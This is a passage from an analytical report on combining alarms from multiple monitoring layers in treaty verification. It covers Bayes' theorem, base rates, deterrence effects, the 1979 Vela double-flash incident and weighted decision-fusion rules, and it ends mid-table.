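### Applying Bayes' theorem

Let π be the probability of a violation before the check (the prior), d the detection probability of the whole system, and f its false alarm probability. Out of all checks, a share πd produces a correct finding of violation, and a share (1 − π)f produces a false one. Bayes' theorem divides the correct findings by all findings:

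positive predictive value = πd ÷ [πd + (1 − π)f].

Dividing the correct findings by the false ones instead gives the odds form, which is easier to use:

odds of a violation after the finding = π/(1 − π) × d/f.

The first factor is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio of the finding. In the running example, the 3-of-6 rule has a likelihood ratio of 0.821/0.00223, or 368. If one check in 1,000 involves a violation, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and a finding raises them to 0.37 to 1, a probability of 27%. A decade of 24,000 checks would then include 24 violations, and the rule would produce about 20 correct findings and 53 false ones.

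The next table gives the positive predictive value of each rule for three priors:

| Rule | Likelihood ratio of a finding | One violation in 100 checks | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 12 | 11% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| OR | 3.8 | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 2-of-6 | 29 | 23% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 3-of-6 | 368 | 79% | 27% | 3.6% |
| 4-of-6 | 6,300 | 98% | 86% | 39% |
| 5-of-6 | 130,000 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 93% |
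| AND | 3 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

With the same sensors and the same 4-of-6 rule, a finding is nearly conclusive if violations occur in one check in 100, but probably wrong if they occur in one in 10,000.

These values are averages over all the findings a rule produces, and a finding that barely meets the rule is weaker evidence than the average one. With a prior of one in 1,000, exactly three alarms imply an 11% chance of a violation, exactly four imply 79%, and exactly five imply 99%. One alarm is enough for a finding under OR, but one alarm with five silences lowers the probability of a violation from 0.1% to 0.016%.

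### The base-rate fallacy

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the test's accuracy and neglect how rare the thing tested for is. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. At least three-quarters of the respondents put the chance that a person with a positive result had the disease at 95% or more, but the correct answer is 2%.

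Many of them probably subtracted the 5% false positive rate from 100%. A minister who learns that the 3-of-6 rule gives a false alarm in only 0.22% of checks could make the same mistake and treat a finding as 99.8% certain, when the probability of a violation might be 27%.

A wrong prior can distort an estimate as much as ignoring the prior. In another question, Morgan and colleagues described a man with no pain or difficulty urinating and asked how likely he was to have a urinary tract infection. The median respondent gave a positive culture about the right weight, a likelihood ratio of 9. But the median estimate was 20% before the test, when the evidence supported at most 1%, and 80% after a positive result, when the evidence supported at most 8%. Setting a prior is harder in treaty verification than in medicine, where doctors can look up how common an infection is, because a treaty that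 does not yet exist has no record of violations.

When violations are rare, reducing false alarms raises the positive predictive value far more than improving detection does. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm probability of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm probability, that share would fall only to 58%. By the same reasoning, a treaty regime with perfect detection and one violation per 1,000 checks would need a false alarm probability below about 1 in 9,000 for 90% of its findings to be correct, and the 3-of-6 rule's rate is twenty times that limit.

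Axelsson also cites research on industrial plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm system well before half its alarms are false. Under the 3-of-6 rule and a prior of one in 1,000, 73% of findings would be false. Inspectors who stopped taking findings seriously would miss real violations that the layers had detected.

### When governments start from different priors

So far the prior has been a known frequency, but in a treaty each government judges it from what it thinks of the other side's aims and past conduct. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that two groups can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence while both reason correctly.

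Suppose two governments receive the same reports from the six layers at one data centre and agree on how reliable each layer is. Before the check, one government puts the chance of a violation there at 1% and the other at 30%. Afterwards they believe the following:

| Layers that alarm | Likelihood ratio | Government with a 1% prior | Government with a 30% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.2% | 6% |
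| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 66% |
| 3 | 129 | 57% | 98% |
| 4 | 3,700 | 97% | 99.9% |

After two alarms, one government thinks the site is almost certainly compliant and another thinks it is probably in violation. They agree about the data, so analyzing it further wouldn't settle the argument.

To be 90% sure of a violation, a government needs odds of 9 to 1. The suspicious government needs a likelihood ratio of 21 to reach those odds, and the trusting one needs 891. Three alarms are enough for the suspicious government but not for the trusting one, while four are enough for both. If only three layers alarm, an independent follow-up inspection could provide the remaining evidence. A result with a likelihood ratio of 12, the same as one ordinary alarm, would raise the trusting government's estimate from 57% to 94%.

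To reach any given level of confidence, the trusting government needs evidence about 42 times as strong as the suspicious one does, which is the ratio of their prior odds. One layer switching from silence to alarm shifts the odds by almost as much. Strong evidence from several independent layers can therefore overcome even large differences in political trust. A regime with a low threshold for findings will produce a lot of weak evidence, which cannot overcome them.

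Governments should also check whether their prior refers to a whole state or a single site. If a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a state is cheating at one of its 200 data centres, but has no idea which, its prior for each site is only 0.15%. A 3-of-6 finding at one site would then imply a 36% chance of a violation there, compared with 99% if the prior for that site were 30%.

Some disputes about compliance have been about facts. In 1987 the Reagan administration listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations of arms agreements, and the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours such agreements, answered each charge. O'Neill classified six of the twelve disputes as mainly about facts and two as mainly about the meaning of the treaty text. The six factual disputes don't show how much of the disagreement came from different priors, because the two sides could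 also have disagreed about how strong the evidence was.

An inspectorate could separate these two sources of disagreement by reporting the likelihood ratio and letting each government apply its own prior. Even governments that agreed on the probability of a violation might disagree about whether to accuse, because they could differ on how bad a missed violation would be compared with a false accusation. O'Neill calls uncertainty about the facts "ambiguity" and uncertainty about what to do "ambivalence."

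### How deterrence changes the meaning of an alarm

The prior also depends on the monitoring. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, describe two decisions that are hard to separate. A state considering cheating must estimate how the inspector will respond to evidence, and the inspector must estimate how inclined the state is to cheat. Better detection should make cheating less attractive. If violations become rarer and false alarms do not, a larger share of alarms will be false.

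A short calculation shows how this can happen. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, divides possible treaty partners into violators, who cheat whatever the monitoring, compliers, who never cheat, and deterrables, who cheat only if it pays. Suppose that in every 1,000 checks, one involves a violator, nine involve deterrables and the rest involve compliers. Lippitz and Strait provide a condition for when a deterrable party complies. If undetected cheating is worth 1 to it, accepted compliance 0.5, detected cheating 0.2 and a false accusation 0 (the numbers are invented, but the order is theirs), it complies when

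0.5 × (1 − f) > 0.2 × d + 1 × (1 − d).

With almost no false alarms, this requires a detection probability above 62.5%. The 4-of-6 rule detects only 54% of violations, so the deterrables cheat. Now suppose engineers improve every layer's detection probability from 60% to 80% without raising its false alarm probability. The rule then detects 90% of violations and the deterrables comply. Switching to 3-of-6 with the old layers would also deter them. Over 24,000 checks:

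| Regime | Violations | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-6, old layers | 240 | 131 | 109 | 2 | 98% |
| 4-of-6, improved layers | 24 | 22 | 2 | 2 | 91% |
| 3-of-6, old layers | 24 | 20 | 4 | 53 | 27% |

Although the improved layers are better in every respect, a finding based on them is more likely to be wrong, because most of the true alarms have disappeared while the number of false alarms hasn't changed. If there were no determined violators at all, every finding would be false.

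The positive predictive value falls only if deterrence reduces the odds of a violation by a larger factor than the improvement raises the likelihood ratio. Here the likelihood ratio rises by a factor of 1.7, from 6,300 to about 10,400, while the prior odds fall by a factor of ten. This example assumes that every deterrable party changes its mind at once, but deterring roughly 40% of violations would be enough to lower the predictive value.

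O'Neill found the same effect in a game in which both sides choose their best strategies. The inspected state cheats if its temptation is above some level, and the observer knows only the range of possible temptations. An improved test raises the likelihood ratio of a "guilty" result from 1.5 to 7.6. The probability of cheating falls from 53% to 12%, and the probability that a guilty result is right falls from 63% to 50%. (O'Neill reports that the observer's expected payoff rises from 0.73 to 0.89. The stated assumptions actually give a rise from 0 to 0.77, so the improvement is larger than the paper claims.)

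Better tests do not always have this effect. In another of O'Neill's examples, the improvement mainly reduces false alarms, and the observer responds by accusing less readily. Cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3% of cases, but the false alarm probability falls from 24% to 10%. On those figures, the share of correct accusations rises from 22% to 43%.

The share of alarms that are real is therefore a poor measure of a verification regime. O'Neill was responding to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to leave as few ambiguous situations as possible. In the table above, the regime with the least ambiguous findings misses 109 violations.

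#### Acting on alarms that are probably false

Under 3-of-6, the deterrables comply because they expect a finding to have consequences. But because they comply, a finding has only a 27% chance of being right. A government that accuses only when a violation is more likely than not would ignore it, and if the deterrables foresee that, they will cheat.

Weissenberger avoids this problem by assuming that the inspector announces a threshold and sticks to it, but acknowledges that an inspector who had induced compliance would be tempted to accept everything. O'Neill thinks it safer not to assume such a commitment unless some political mechanism enforces it. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model cyberattacks and find that committing in advance to a retaliation policy reduces attacks. But they find that the defender should not always commit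 to retaliate more after every signal, because some signals are more likely to be mistakes once attackers become less aggressive.

In the model by Baliga and colleagues, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. A state that expects to be accused anyway gains less from complying, as the condition from Lippitz and Strait shows. With the values used above, a false alarm probability of 60% or more would make cheating worthwhile even if detection were certain. In Baliga and colleagues' model, however, detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the new detections do not identify the attacker. They explain that misidentifying an attacker is worse than missing the attack, because the defender is reluctant to retaliate against other attackers after a signal that could be a misidentification.

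How much monitoring is worth having also depends on the prior. Weissenberger compares monitoring just strict enough to deter with no monitoring at all, for a partner who is either a complier or deterrable. Leaving aside the expense of the equipment, monitoring is better if

probability that the partner is deterrable > f × (cost of a false accusation ÷ cost of a missed violation).

If a false accusation is half as bad as a miss, the 3-of-6 rule passes this test whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 0.11%, so a government would prefer no monitoring only if it trusted its partner almost completely.

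Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derives the related paradox that the better a verification technology is, the less often countries will use it. The treaty's terms can matter as well as its monitoring. Weissenberger (1992), in *Deterrence and the design of treaty verification systems*, sets out a method for choosing both together, using limits on underground nuclear tests as the example.

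## What happened when one satellite alone reported a nuclear test in 1979?

On 22 September 1979, two light sensors on Vela 6911, an American satellite, recorded a double flash typical of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. The flash came from a region about 3,000 miles across that included the southern tip of Africa and parts of the South Atlantic and Indian Oceans. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited such explosions, and the two main suspects, Israel and South Africa, had both joined it. No other satellite recorded the flash, so the US government had to decide how far to trust a single satellite's alarm.

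According to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), a collection of declassified documents, Vela satellites had detected 41 double flashes before this one, and later data confirmed that all 41 were nuclear explosions. That record is strong but not conclusive, because even if 7% of double flashes were false alarms, there would be a 5% chance of getting 41 true ones in a row. The earlier explosions also came from countries known to be testing, which made those alarms more believable from the start than one from an empty ocean.

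### How a nuclear explosion flashes twice

Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, explain why a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces two pulses of light. Within a microsecond the explosion turns the bomb into plasma at about 10 million kelvin. X-rays from the plasma heat the nearby air to about a million kelvin and create a fireball, which expands behind a shock front. The fireball's brightness depends on its size and surface temperature. At first the effect of its growth outweighs that of its cooling, so the light rises to a first peak. Then cooling has the larger effect and the light fades, because the opaque shocked air hides the hotter gas inside. As the shock expands and cools further, it becomes transparent, light escapes from the interior, and the brightness climbs to a second peak. The second pulse lasts about 100 times as long as the first and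 contains 99% of the energy.

The timing of the two pulses of light depends on the size of the explosion. In 1979 the light reached its minimum after about 5 milliseconds and its second peak after 53, which fits an explosion of one or two kilotons. Lightning, cosmic rays and direct sunlight had triggered Vela sensors hundreds of thousands of times, but natural processes were thought able to imitate only one of the two pulses.

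### One satellite with two sensors

Vela 6911's twin, Vela 6909, could no longer watch the Earth after December 1977, when it ran out of the propellant that kept it correctly pointed. Controllers then stopped adjusting the spacing of the three remaining satellites, which reduced their coverage. The other two Velas recorded nothing, and neither did two early-warning satellites whose views partly overlapped with Vela 6911's. A search of the early-warning satellites' infrared data also found no explosion. The event may have been outside their view, or thick cloud may have weakened the light.

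Silence from another sensor counts against an alarm only to the extent that the sensor would have detected a real event. If the sensor almost never gives false alarms, its silence divides the odds of an explosion by ten if it had a 90% chance of detecting one, but by only 1.25 if it had a 20% chance. Three scientists who reviewed the data for the CIA in October 1979 concluded that no other sensor should clearly have detected the event, according to a synopsis in the National Security Archive (1979). But Alan Berman, who was research director of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) at the time, recalled in *The VELA Incident* (Berman, 2019) a CIA sensor system that should have detected an explosion and did not. He does not name the system, so outsiders cannot judge how much its silence should count.

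The two sensors on Vela 6911 were about 30 cm apart and had separate trigger circuits. Their agreement makes it unlikely that an electronic fault or a cosmic ray in one sensor caused the signal. It is much weaker evidence against causes that would affect both sensors, such as sunlight glinting off debris near the satellite. Treating the sensors as conditionally independent and multiplying their likelihood ratios would therefore overstate the evidence for a nuclear test.

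The pair of sensors could, however, help show how far away the light was. Two sensors looking at a distant explosion receive the same light, so the relationship between their readings should stay constant. A nearby object appears in a different part of each sensor's field of view, and that relationship can change as the object moves. Most of the later dispute about the flash concerned this comparison.

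### The Ruina panel

In October 1979 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, appointed a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Under its charter, in the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Explosion Panel*, the panel was to investigate natural causes and satellite malfunction and to review data that might corroborate the signal. The Archive's *Evening Report* (1979) shows that the panel was already somewhat sceptical after its first meetings, because it had seen non-nuclear signals that resembled nuclear ones in some respects.

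The panel accepted that the first pulse matched those of 12 earlier explosions that Vela 6911 had recorded. But in the second pulse, the two sensors' readings differed by more than their sensitivities could explain, which suggested a source close to the satellite. The Vela satellites had also recorded about a hundred unexplained signals, known as the "zoo". The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. A White House memorandum in the National Security Archive lists the lack of persuasive corroboration as a further reason for the panel's verdict.

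In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion", although it could not calculate a probability or rule an explosion out. One member said afterwards that the panel had begun with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an explosion and ended with 4 to 1 against. That change is equivalent to a combined likelihood ratio of 1/16 for everything the panel had learned. Another member, Wolfgang Panofsky, later called the conclusion a "Scotch verdict", meaning not proven. That differs from "probably not", because a case can be unproven even when an explosion is likely.

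Most of the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories disagreed with the panel. In October 1979 the intelligence community had high confidence that a nuclear explosion had occurred. In 1980 analysts at the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories and the contractor Mission Research all favoured an explosion as the explanation, as did the Defense Intelligence Agency. All of these opinions relied heavily on the same recording from one satellite, so they were not independent evidence. An intelligence study from December 1979 should not count as evidence of an explosion, because the National Security Council had asked its writers to assume that one had occurred.

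### Was the satellite at fault?

Wright and De Geer argue that reflected sunlight could have caused the mismatch in the second pulse. The sensors normally suppressed this background light electronically, but stopped doing so once a flash triggered them. Because the satellite rotated every 64 seconds, the background changed during a recording. In recordings of earlier explosions, this disturbance typically began about 100 milliseconds after the trigger, and the panel cut those recordings off at that point before comparing them with the 1979 signal. In tests after September 1979, the disturbance on Vela 6911 sometimes began after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2, which is early enough to distort a second pulse that peaks at 53 milliseconds.

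The panel's report also failed to mention that, from July 1972 to March 1978, a memory fault on Vela 6911 erased everything after about the first 30 milliseconds of each nuclear recording. The satellite had therefore not recorded a complete flash from any confirmed explosion with both sensors in the seven years before the alarm. This gap weakens the panel's argument that the mismatch was unprecedented, because an ageing satellite might have produced it in any explosion. It also leaves the alternative unconfirmed, because no known explosion shows such an early disturbance. Laser calibration had found both sensors working normally.

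The meteoroid explanation has larger gaps. Analysts found that, to produce both readings, a single piece of debris would need to be about 1 mm across, have a tiny reflective facet, and drift past at 1 metre per second on a very particular path. The research institute SRI estimated that two meteoroids would produce such a signal about once in a billion years. The panel suggested a cloud of debris instead but did not model it. Wright and De Geer point out that only six of the satellite's 24 solar panels adjoined the sensors, and most of the debris from a hit on those six would have flown away from the sensors' view.

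The zoo showed that the satellites produced signals with no known cause, so long odds against particular accidents do not rule out a false alarm. Wright and De Geer therefore estimated how often a zoo event would resemble the 1979 signal. Of 83 events in 22.8 sensor-years, about 39 were no brighter than a limit set just above the 1979 signal, and 3 lasted more than 100 milliseconds. If brightness and duration are independent, 39/83 × 3/83, or 1.7%, of zoo events should have both properties. Wright and De Geer concluded that such an event would occur once in 5,000 zoo events, or once in almost 1,400 sensor-years. But 1.7% is one event in 59, or one in about 16 sensor-years, so the zoo should already contain one or two such events.

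The shape of the signal is better evidence. No zoo event had a first pulse that looked nuclear on both sensors, and none lasted longer than about 300 milliseconds, while the 1979 signal lasted 380. Even so, finding no such event among 83 is compatible with such events making up as much as 3.5% of all zoo events.

### Sound in the ocean

Hydrophones (underwater microphones) can also detect an explosion at sea, but not a meteoroid striking a satellite. Sound in the ocean travels slowest at a depth of roughly a kilometre, and the higher speeds above and below bend it back towards that depth, so it can travel thousands of kilometres with little loss. At Press's request, the NRL searched hydrophone recordings for an explosion. Its report of about 300 pages is still secret, but De Geer and Wright (2018), in a companion to the paper on the flash, reconstruct the main results from declassified letters.

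Three hydrophones near Ascension Island, in the South Atlantic, recorded a strong pulse at 02:43 universal time, 110 minutes after the flash. The order in which the sound reached them showed that it came from roughly south-southwest, and the way the pulse had spread out suggested a path of about 10,000 km. Sound travelling at 1.5 km per second would cover that distance in 111 minutes, so the pulse would have started at about 00:52, almost exactly when the satellite recorded the flash. The match is less precise than it looks, because an error of 5% in the path length would move the starting time by more than five minutes.

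The NRL placed the explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, southeast of South Africa. The direct distance from there to Ascension is only about 6,600 km, so if this location is right, the pulse must have been an echo. De Geer and Wright suggest that it bounced off an undersea ridge near the South Sandwich Islands. Berman recalled that Ruina found the idea of an echo preposterous, but reflected signals are common in underwater acoustics and can be as strong as direct ones.

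The panel and the NRL also disagreed about how unusual the pulse was. The panel described signals only a few decibels above the noise and counted 176 signals above background in 156 hours. The NRL reported a pulse 25 decibels above the noise, or about 300 times as powerful, and found nothing similar in the 30 days before or after.

Suppose a signal counts as a match if it starts within five minutes of the flash. At the panel's rate of 1.1 signals an hour, the chance of a coincidental match is about 17%. If there were no similar signals in 60 days, the rate is probably below one every 20 days, and the chance of a coincidental match is below about 1 in 2,900. The choice of which signals to count therefore changes the strength of this evidence by a factor of about 500.

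De Geer and Wright think the two groups may have examined different signals. A station in Newfoundland also recorded a sound, and the direct signal at Ascension was apparently weaker than the echo. But the NRL's count may exaggerate how rare the pulse was. The laboratory counted another signal as similar only if it was at least 22 decibels above the noise, lasted 8 to 32 seconds and had a matching frequency pattern. If it chose these criteria after examining the pulse, it would have been hard for anything else to meet them. The NRL also relied on comparisons with French tests at Pacific atolls, and De Geer and Wright acknowledge that the sea floor around the Prince Edward Islands is rather different from that around the atolls.

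### Iodine in sheep

Iodine-131 is a nuclear fission product with a half-life of eight days. It collects in the thyroid glands of grazing animals, so Lester Van Middlesworth of the University of Tennessee regularly tested glands from sheep slaughtered in Melbourne. A weather study found that fallout from the suspected site could have passed over southeastern Australia on 26 September, when rain fell on sheep pastures there. Glands from sheep slaughtered on 22 October appeared to contain about 1.9 picocuries of iodine-131 per gram, compared with 100 to 1,000 after French tests in earlier years.

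By the time Van Middlesworth measured those glands on 12 November, more than 98% of any iodine from September would have decayed. At first he thought they contained none. He changed his mind in February 1980, when he measured the samples again and the signal from the first measurement had gone. He then put that signal at 6 standard deviations above background. Keith Marlow of the NRL put it at 5, and Harold Beck, at an Energy Department laboratory, at only 1. In February 1981 all three agreed on 3.1, and De Geer and Wright calculate 3.2.

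Counting noise alone would produce a peak of 3.1 standard deviations about once in 1,000 measurements. With samples from three dates, the chance of at least one such peak is about 0.3%. Beck worried instead that decay products of radon might have produced the signal. Van Middlesworth's later measurements rule out long-lived contamination of the glands, but not a temporary rise in the laboratory's radon during the first measurement. De Geer and Wright themselves suggest varying radon as the reason two methods gave results for the October sample that differed by a factor of three. They also found a second iodine line in the combined data, but it was stronger than the first line implied, apparently because of noise.

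The panel gave the sheep evidence little attention. Panofsky later wrote that the detector had no shielding, but De Geer and Wright say that four inches of lead shielded it and that he had confused it with another instrument in the laboratory. They also looked for a civilian source of the iodine and found no realistic one.

By a rough calculation, someone who accepted the panel member's odds of 4 to 1 against an explosion, but had given the sound and the iodine no weight, would need a further likelihood ratio of 36 to become 90% sure that there was one. On the panel's count of background signals, the sound has a likelihood ratio of at most about 6, so the iodine would have to provide another factor of 6. If the NRL's count is right, the sound could be enough without the iodine.

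### What the searches did not find

The United States also looked for radioactive debris in the air, rain and upper atmosphere, and an extensive search by aircraft found none. The panel had written that fallout would be decisive evidence of an explosion. DIA analysts replied that a small explosion near the sea surface might leave no detectable debris, and De Geer and Wright add that a storm would have washed most of it into the sea nearby. If they are right, the failure to find debris is only weak evidence against an explosion.

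Searching in many places also makes false corroboration more likely. In November 1979 scientists in New Zealand reported short-lived radioactive substances in rainwater, then found that their samples had been contaminated. A radio telescope in Puerto Rico detected a ripple in the upper atmosphere that had perhaps a 1-in-50 chance of occurring at that time by coincidence. Ten independent searches, each with that chance of a false match, would have an 18% chance of producing at least one false match. The sound and the iodine are better evidence than the ripple, but both came from the same wide search.

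### The politics of the finding

The historians Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, describe the political risks that a confirmed test posed for the Carter administration. Egypt and Israel had signed the peace treaty Carter negotiated only six months earlier. If Israel had broken the test ban, American law and policy would have pointed towards sanctions against it. A South African test would have disrupted talks about that country's nuclear programme. The administration decided to resume those talks after the panel reached its first conclusions.

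Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had been one of the three scientists advising the CIA, wrote in an October 1979 letter that he would bet 2 to 1 on an explosion. He also proposed a larger review by sceptical experts and suggested four people, three of whom joined him on the Ruina panel. Garwin changed his mind while serving on it. Press restricted the panel to technical questions, so it did not combine the satellite data with intelligence about who might be testing. An Israeli missile engineer at MIT gave Ruina information that seemed to point to an Israeli test. Ruina passed it on to officials, who considered it speculative.

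The timing also limited what the panel could consider. The NRL had briefed the panel but did not send its full report to the White House until 30 June 1980, five weeks after the panel had finished. Garwin (2019) asked how a panel report completed by January 1980 could have used the laboratory's work. Jack Varona, a senior DIA official, called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". These criticisms do not prove that the panel's members shaped their findings to suit the White House. Berman believed that the administration had buried the NRL report, but he still thought Ruina was an honest man who believed the panel's findings.

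Berman had a stake in the argument too, and his memory is not always reliable. In 2019 he recalled that the flash came ten minutes before sunrise on the islands' highest peak, to within a second, the usual time for an American or Soviet test. De Geer and Wright put dawn there almost two and a half hours after the flash.

According to Berman, the NRL claimed a preponderance of evidence but not proof beyond doubt, and Ruina's panel objected that the case was not beyond doubt, so the two groups were partly applying different standards of proof. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that American scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb, but his administration never publicly accused anyone. Burr and Cohen think a test is the more likely explanation but call the debate somewhat inconclusive, and *The Vela Incident*, a recent overview on Space.com, also treats the question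 as open. As long as the NRL report remains secret, outside scientists cannot check its count of similar sounds, on which much of the case for an explosion depends.

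## What is the best way to combine alarms from unequal layers?

Counting alarms gives each one equal weight, which wastes information when some layers are more reliable than others. In *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, Chair and Varshney (1986) derived a rule that weights each report by the error rates of the layer that sent it. This rule is optimal for combining yes-or-no reports if the layers are conditionally independent and their error rates are known.

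### Deriving the Chair-Varshney rule

Write Pd for a layer's detection probability and Pf for its false alarm probability. Both can differ from layer to layer. The derivation takes four steps:

1. If there is a violation, an alarming layer had probability Pd of alarming and a silent layer had probability 1 − Pd of staying silent. Under conditional independence, the probability of the whole pattern of reports is the product of these terms.
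2. If the party is complying, the same product applies with Pf in place of Pd.
3. Dividing the first product by the second gives the pattern's likelihood ratio. Each alarming layer contributes a factor of Pd/Pf, and each silent layer a factor of (1 − Pd)/(1 − Pf).
4. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the order of the patterns. The rule declares a violation if

Σ log(Pd/Pf) over alarming layers + Σ log((1 − Pd)/(1 − Pf)) over silent layers > log η.

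Chair and Varshney set the threshold η by expected cost, which requires a prior probability of violation. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) uses the same weights under the Neyman-Pearson criterion, which requires no prior.

The table describes three invented layers, one precise, one middling and one noisy. Its last two columns give each report's likelihood ratio, with the natural logarithm in brackets.

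| Layer | Pd | Pf | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0.7 | 0.001 | 700 (+6.55) | 0.30 (−1.20) |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 (+2.48) | 0.42 (−0.86) |
| Noisy | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 (+0.98) | 0.29 (−1.25) |

Silence is evidence against a violation because a layer that usually detects violations would probably have alarmed if there had been one. The noisy layer's silence is stronger evidence than its alarm, because silence divides the odds of a violation by 3.5, while an alarm multiplies them by only 2.7. A layer provides no evidence if it is equally likely to alarm whether or not there is a violation. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* that this can happen at any alarm rate, not only at 50%.

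### When simple voting is optimal

For identical layers, the sum depends only on the number of alarms, so the rule reduces to k-of-n. In the running example, six silences give a total of −5.19, and each layer that switches from silence to alarm adds 3.35.

Simple voting can also be optimal for unequal layers if the differences are small enough. With three layers, 2-of-3 is the best rule for some threshold as long as the largest influence is no greater than the other two combined. A layer's influence is the gap between its two logarithms, which is 7.75 for the precise layer, 3.35 for the middling one and 2.23 for the noisy one. Since 7.75 exceeds the other two combined (5.58), 2-of-3 is not optimal here. It would become optimal for some threshold if the precise layer gave false alarms in more than about 0.9% of checks.

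Economists derived the same weights while studying group decisions. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how people with a common goal but different abilities should choose between two options, as when three department heads manage a firm. If a person is right with probability p, whichever option is correct, the best weight for that person's vote is log(p/(1 − p)). This is the Chair-Varshney weight for a layer with Pd = p and Pf = 1 − p.

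Shapley and Grofman (1984) show in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* that the best rule for a group of three who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time is to follow the third person and ignore the others. If the first person's accuracy rises to 65%, a simple majority becomes best. In their second example, a group of five has accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone. The weighted rule, which follows the two best members when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't, is right 92.7% of the time.

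### Ranking the eight patterns

Three layers can produce eight patterns of reports. The table ranks them by likelihood ratio. In each row, the last two columns describe a rule that declares a violation on that row's pattern and every pattern above it.

| Layers that alarm | Likelihood ratio | False alarm probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 22,400 | 0.0015% | 33.6% |
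| Precise and middling | 2,400 | 0.005% | 42.0% |
| Precise and noisy | 786 | 0.03% | 64.4% |
| Precise only | 84 | 0.1% | 70.0% |
| Middling and noisy | 9.6 | 1.6% | 84.4% |
| Middling only | 1.03 | 5.1% | 88.0% |
| Noisy only | 0.34 | 33.6% | 97.6% |
| None | 0.04 | 100% | 100% |

The 2-of-3 rule has a false alarm probability of 1.5% and a detection probability of 78.8%. It triggers when the middling and noisy layers alarm together but not when the precise layer alarms alone, even though the lone alarm is almost nine times stronger evidence. Adding that lone alarm as a trigger gives the rule in the fifth row, which raises the detection probability by 5.6 percentage points and the false alarm probability by only 0.07 points.

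A treaty would not need to contain any logarithms to use this rule. Giving the precise layer two votes and the others one each, and requiring two votes for a finding, produces exactly the same decisions. Shapley and Grofman show that many different sets of weights can define the same winning coalitions, so a regime can round its weights to a simple points system. (The nuclear test ban network also uses weighted criteria.)

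### Meeting a false alarm limit

Under the Neyman-Pearson criterion, the inspectorate works down the ranking and stops before the false alarm probability exceeds the limit. With a 2% limit it stops at the fifth row, but with a 1% limit it stops at the fourth, where the false alarm probability is only 0.1%. Because there are only eight patterns, the inspectorate can choose only among the false alarm levels in the table, and stopping a row earlier lowers the detection probability by 14 percentage points.

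Randomising fills the gaps. Zeng, Ren and Wu (2021), in *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion*, give the formula for the probability of declaring a violation on the borderline pattern:

λ = (limit − false alarm probability of the patterns above) ÷ probability of the borderline pattern under compliance.

For a 1% limit, this is (1% − 0.1%) ÷ 1.5%, or about 0.6. The regime would always act on the top four patterns, and would act 60% of the time when only the middling and noisy layers alarm. The false alarm probability is then exactly 1%. Detection is 78.6%, almost the same as under the 2-of-3 rule, with a third fewer false alarms. Randomising between two neighbouring rules can reach any point on the straight line between them on the ROC curve.

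If a finding leads only to a follow-up inspection, a lottery might be acceptable, and the regime could inspect a random 60% of the borderline sites.

Thomopoulos and colleagues proved that two identical layers cannot detect more violations than a single layer with the same overall false alarm probability. The best rule for two layers is to act on every double alarm and on half of the single alarms, chosen at random, which only matches the detection probability of one layer. In the running example, where each layer has a 5% false alarm probability and detects 60% of violations, three layers held to an overall false alarm probability of 5% detect 74%.

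More layers do not always help either, if one is far better than the rest. If the combined false alarm probability is limited to the precise layer's 0.1%, the best rule for the three layers above is to follow the precise layer alone.

### What happens when the error rates are wrong?

The rule's main weakness is that its weights require known error rates. Understating Pf is dangerous because it makes an alarm look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose the precise layer gives false alarms in 2% of checks instead of the assumed 0.1%, perhaps because its designers tested it in a laboratory and real data centres produce more unusual readings. When only that layer raises an alarm, the likelihood ratio is then 4.2 instead of 84. With one violation per 100 checks, an inspectorate using the wrong figure would estimate a 46% probability of a violation when the true probability is 4%.

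The error affects the rules to different degrees:

| Rule | False alarm probability if the precise layer's Pf is 0.1% | If it is really 2% | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
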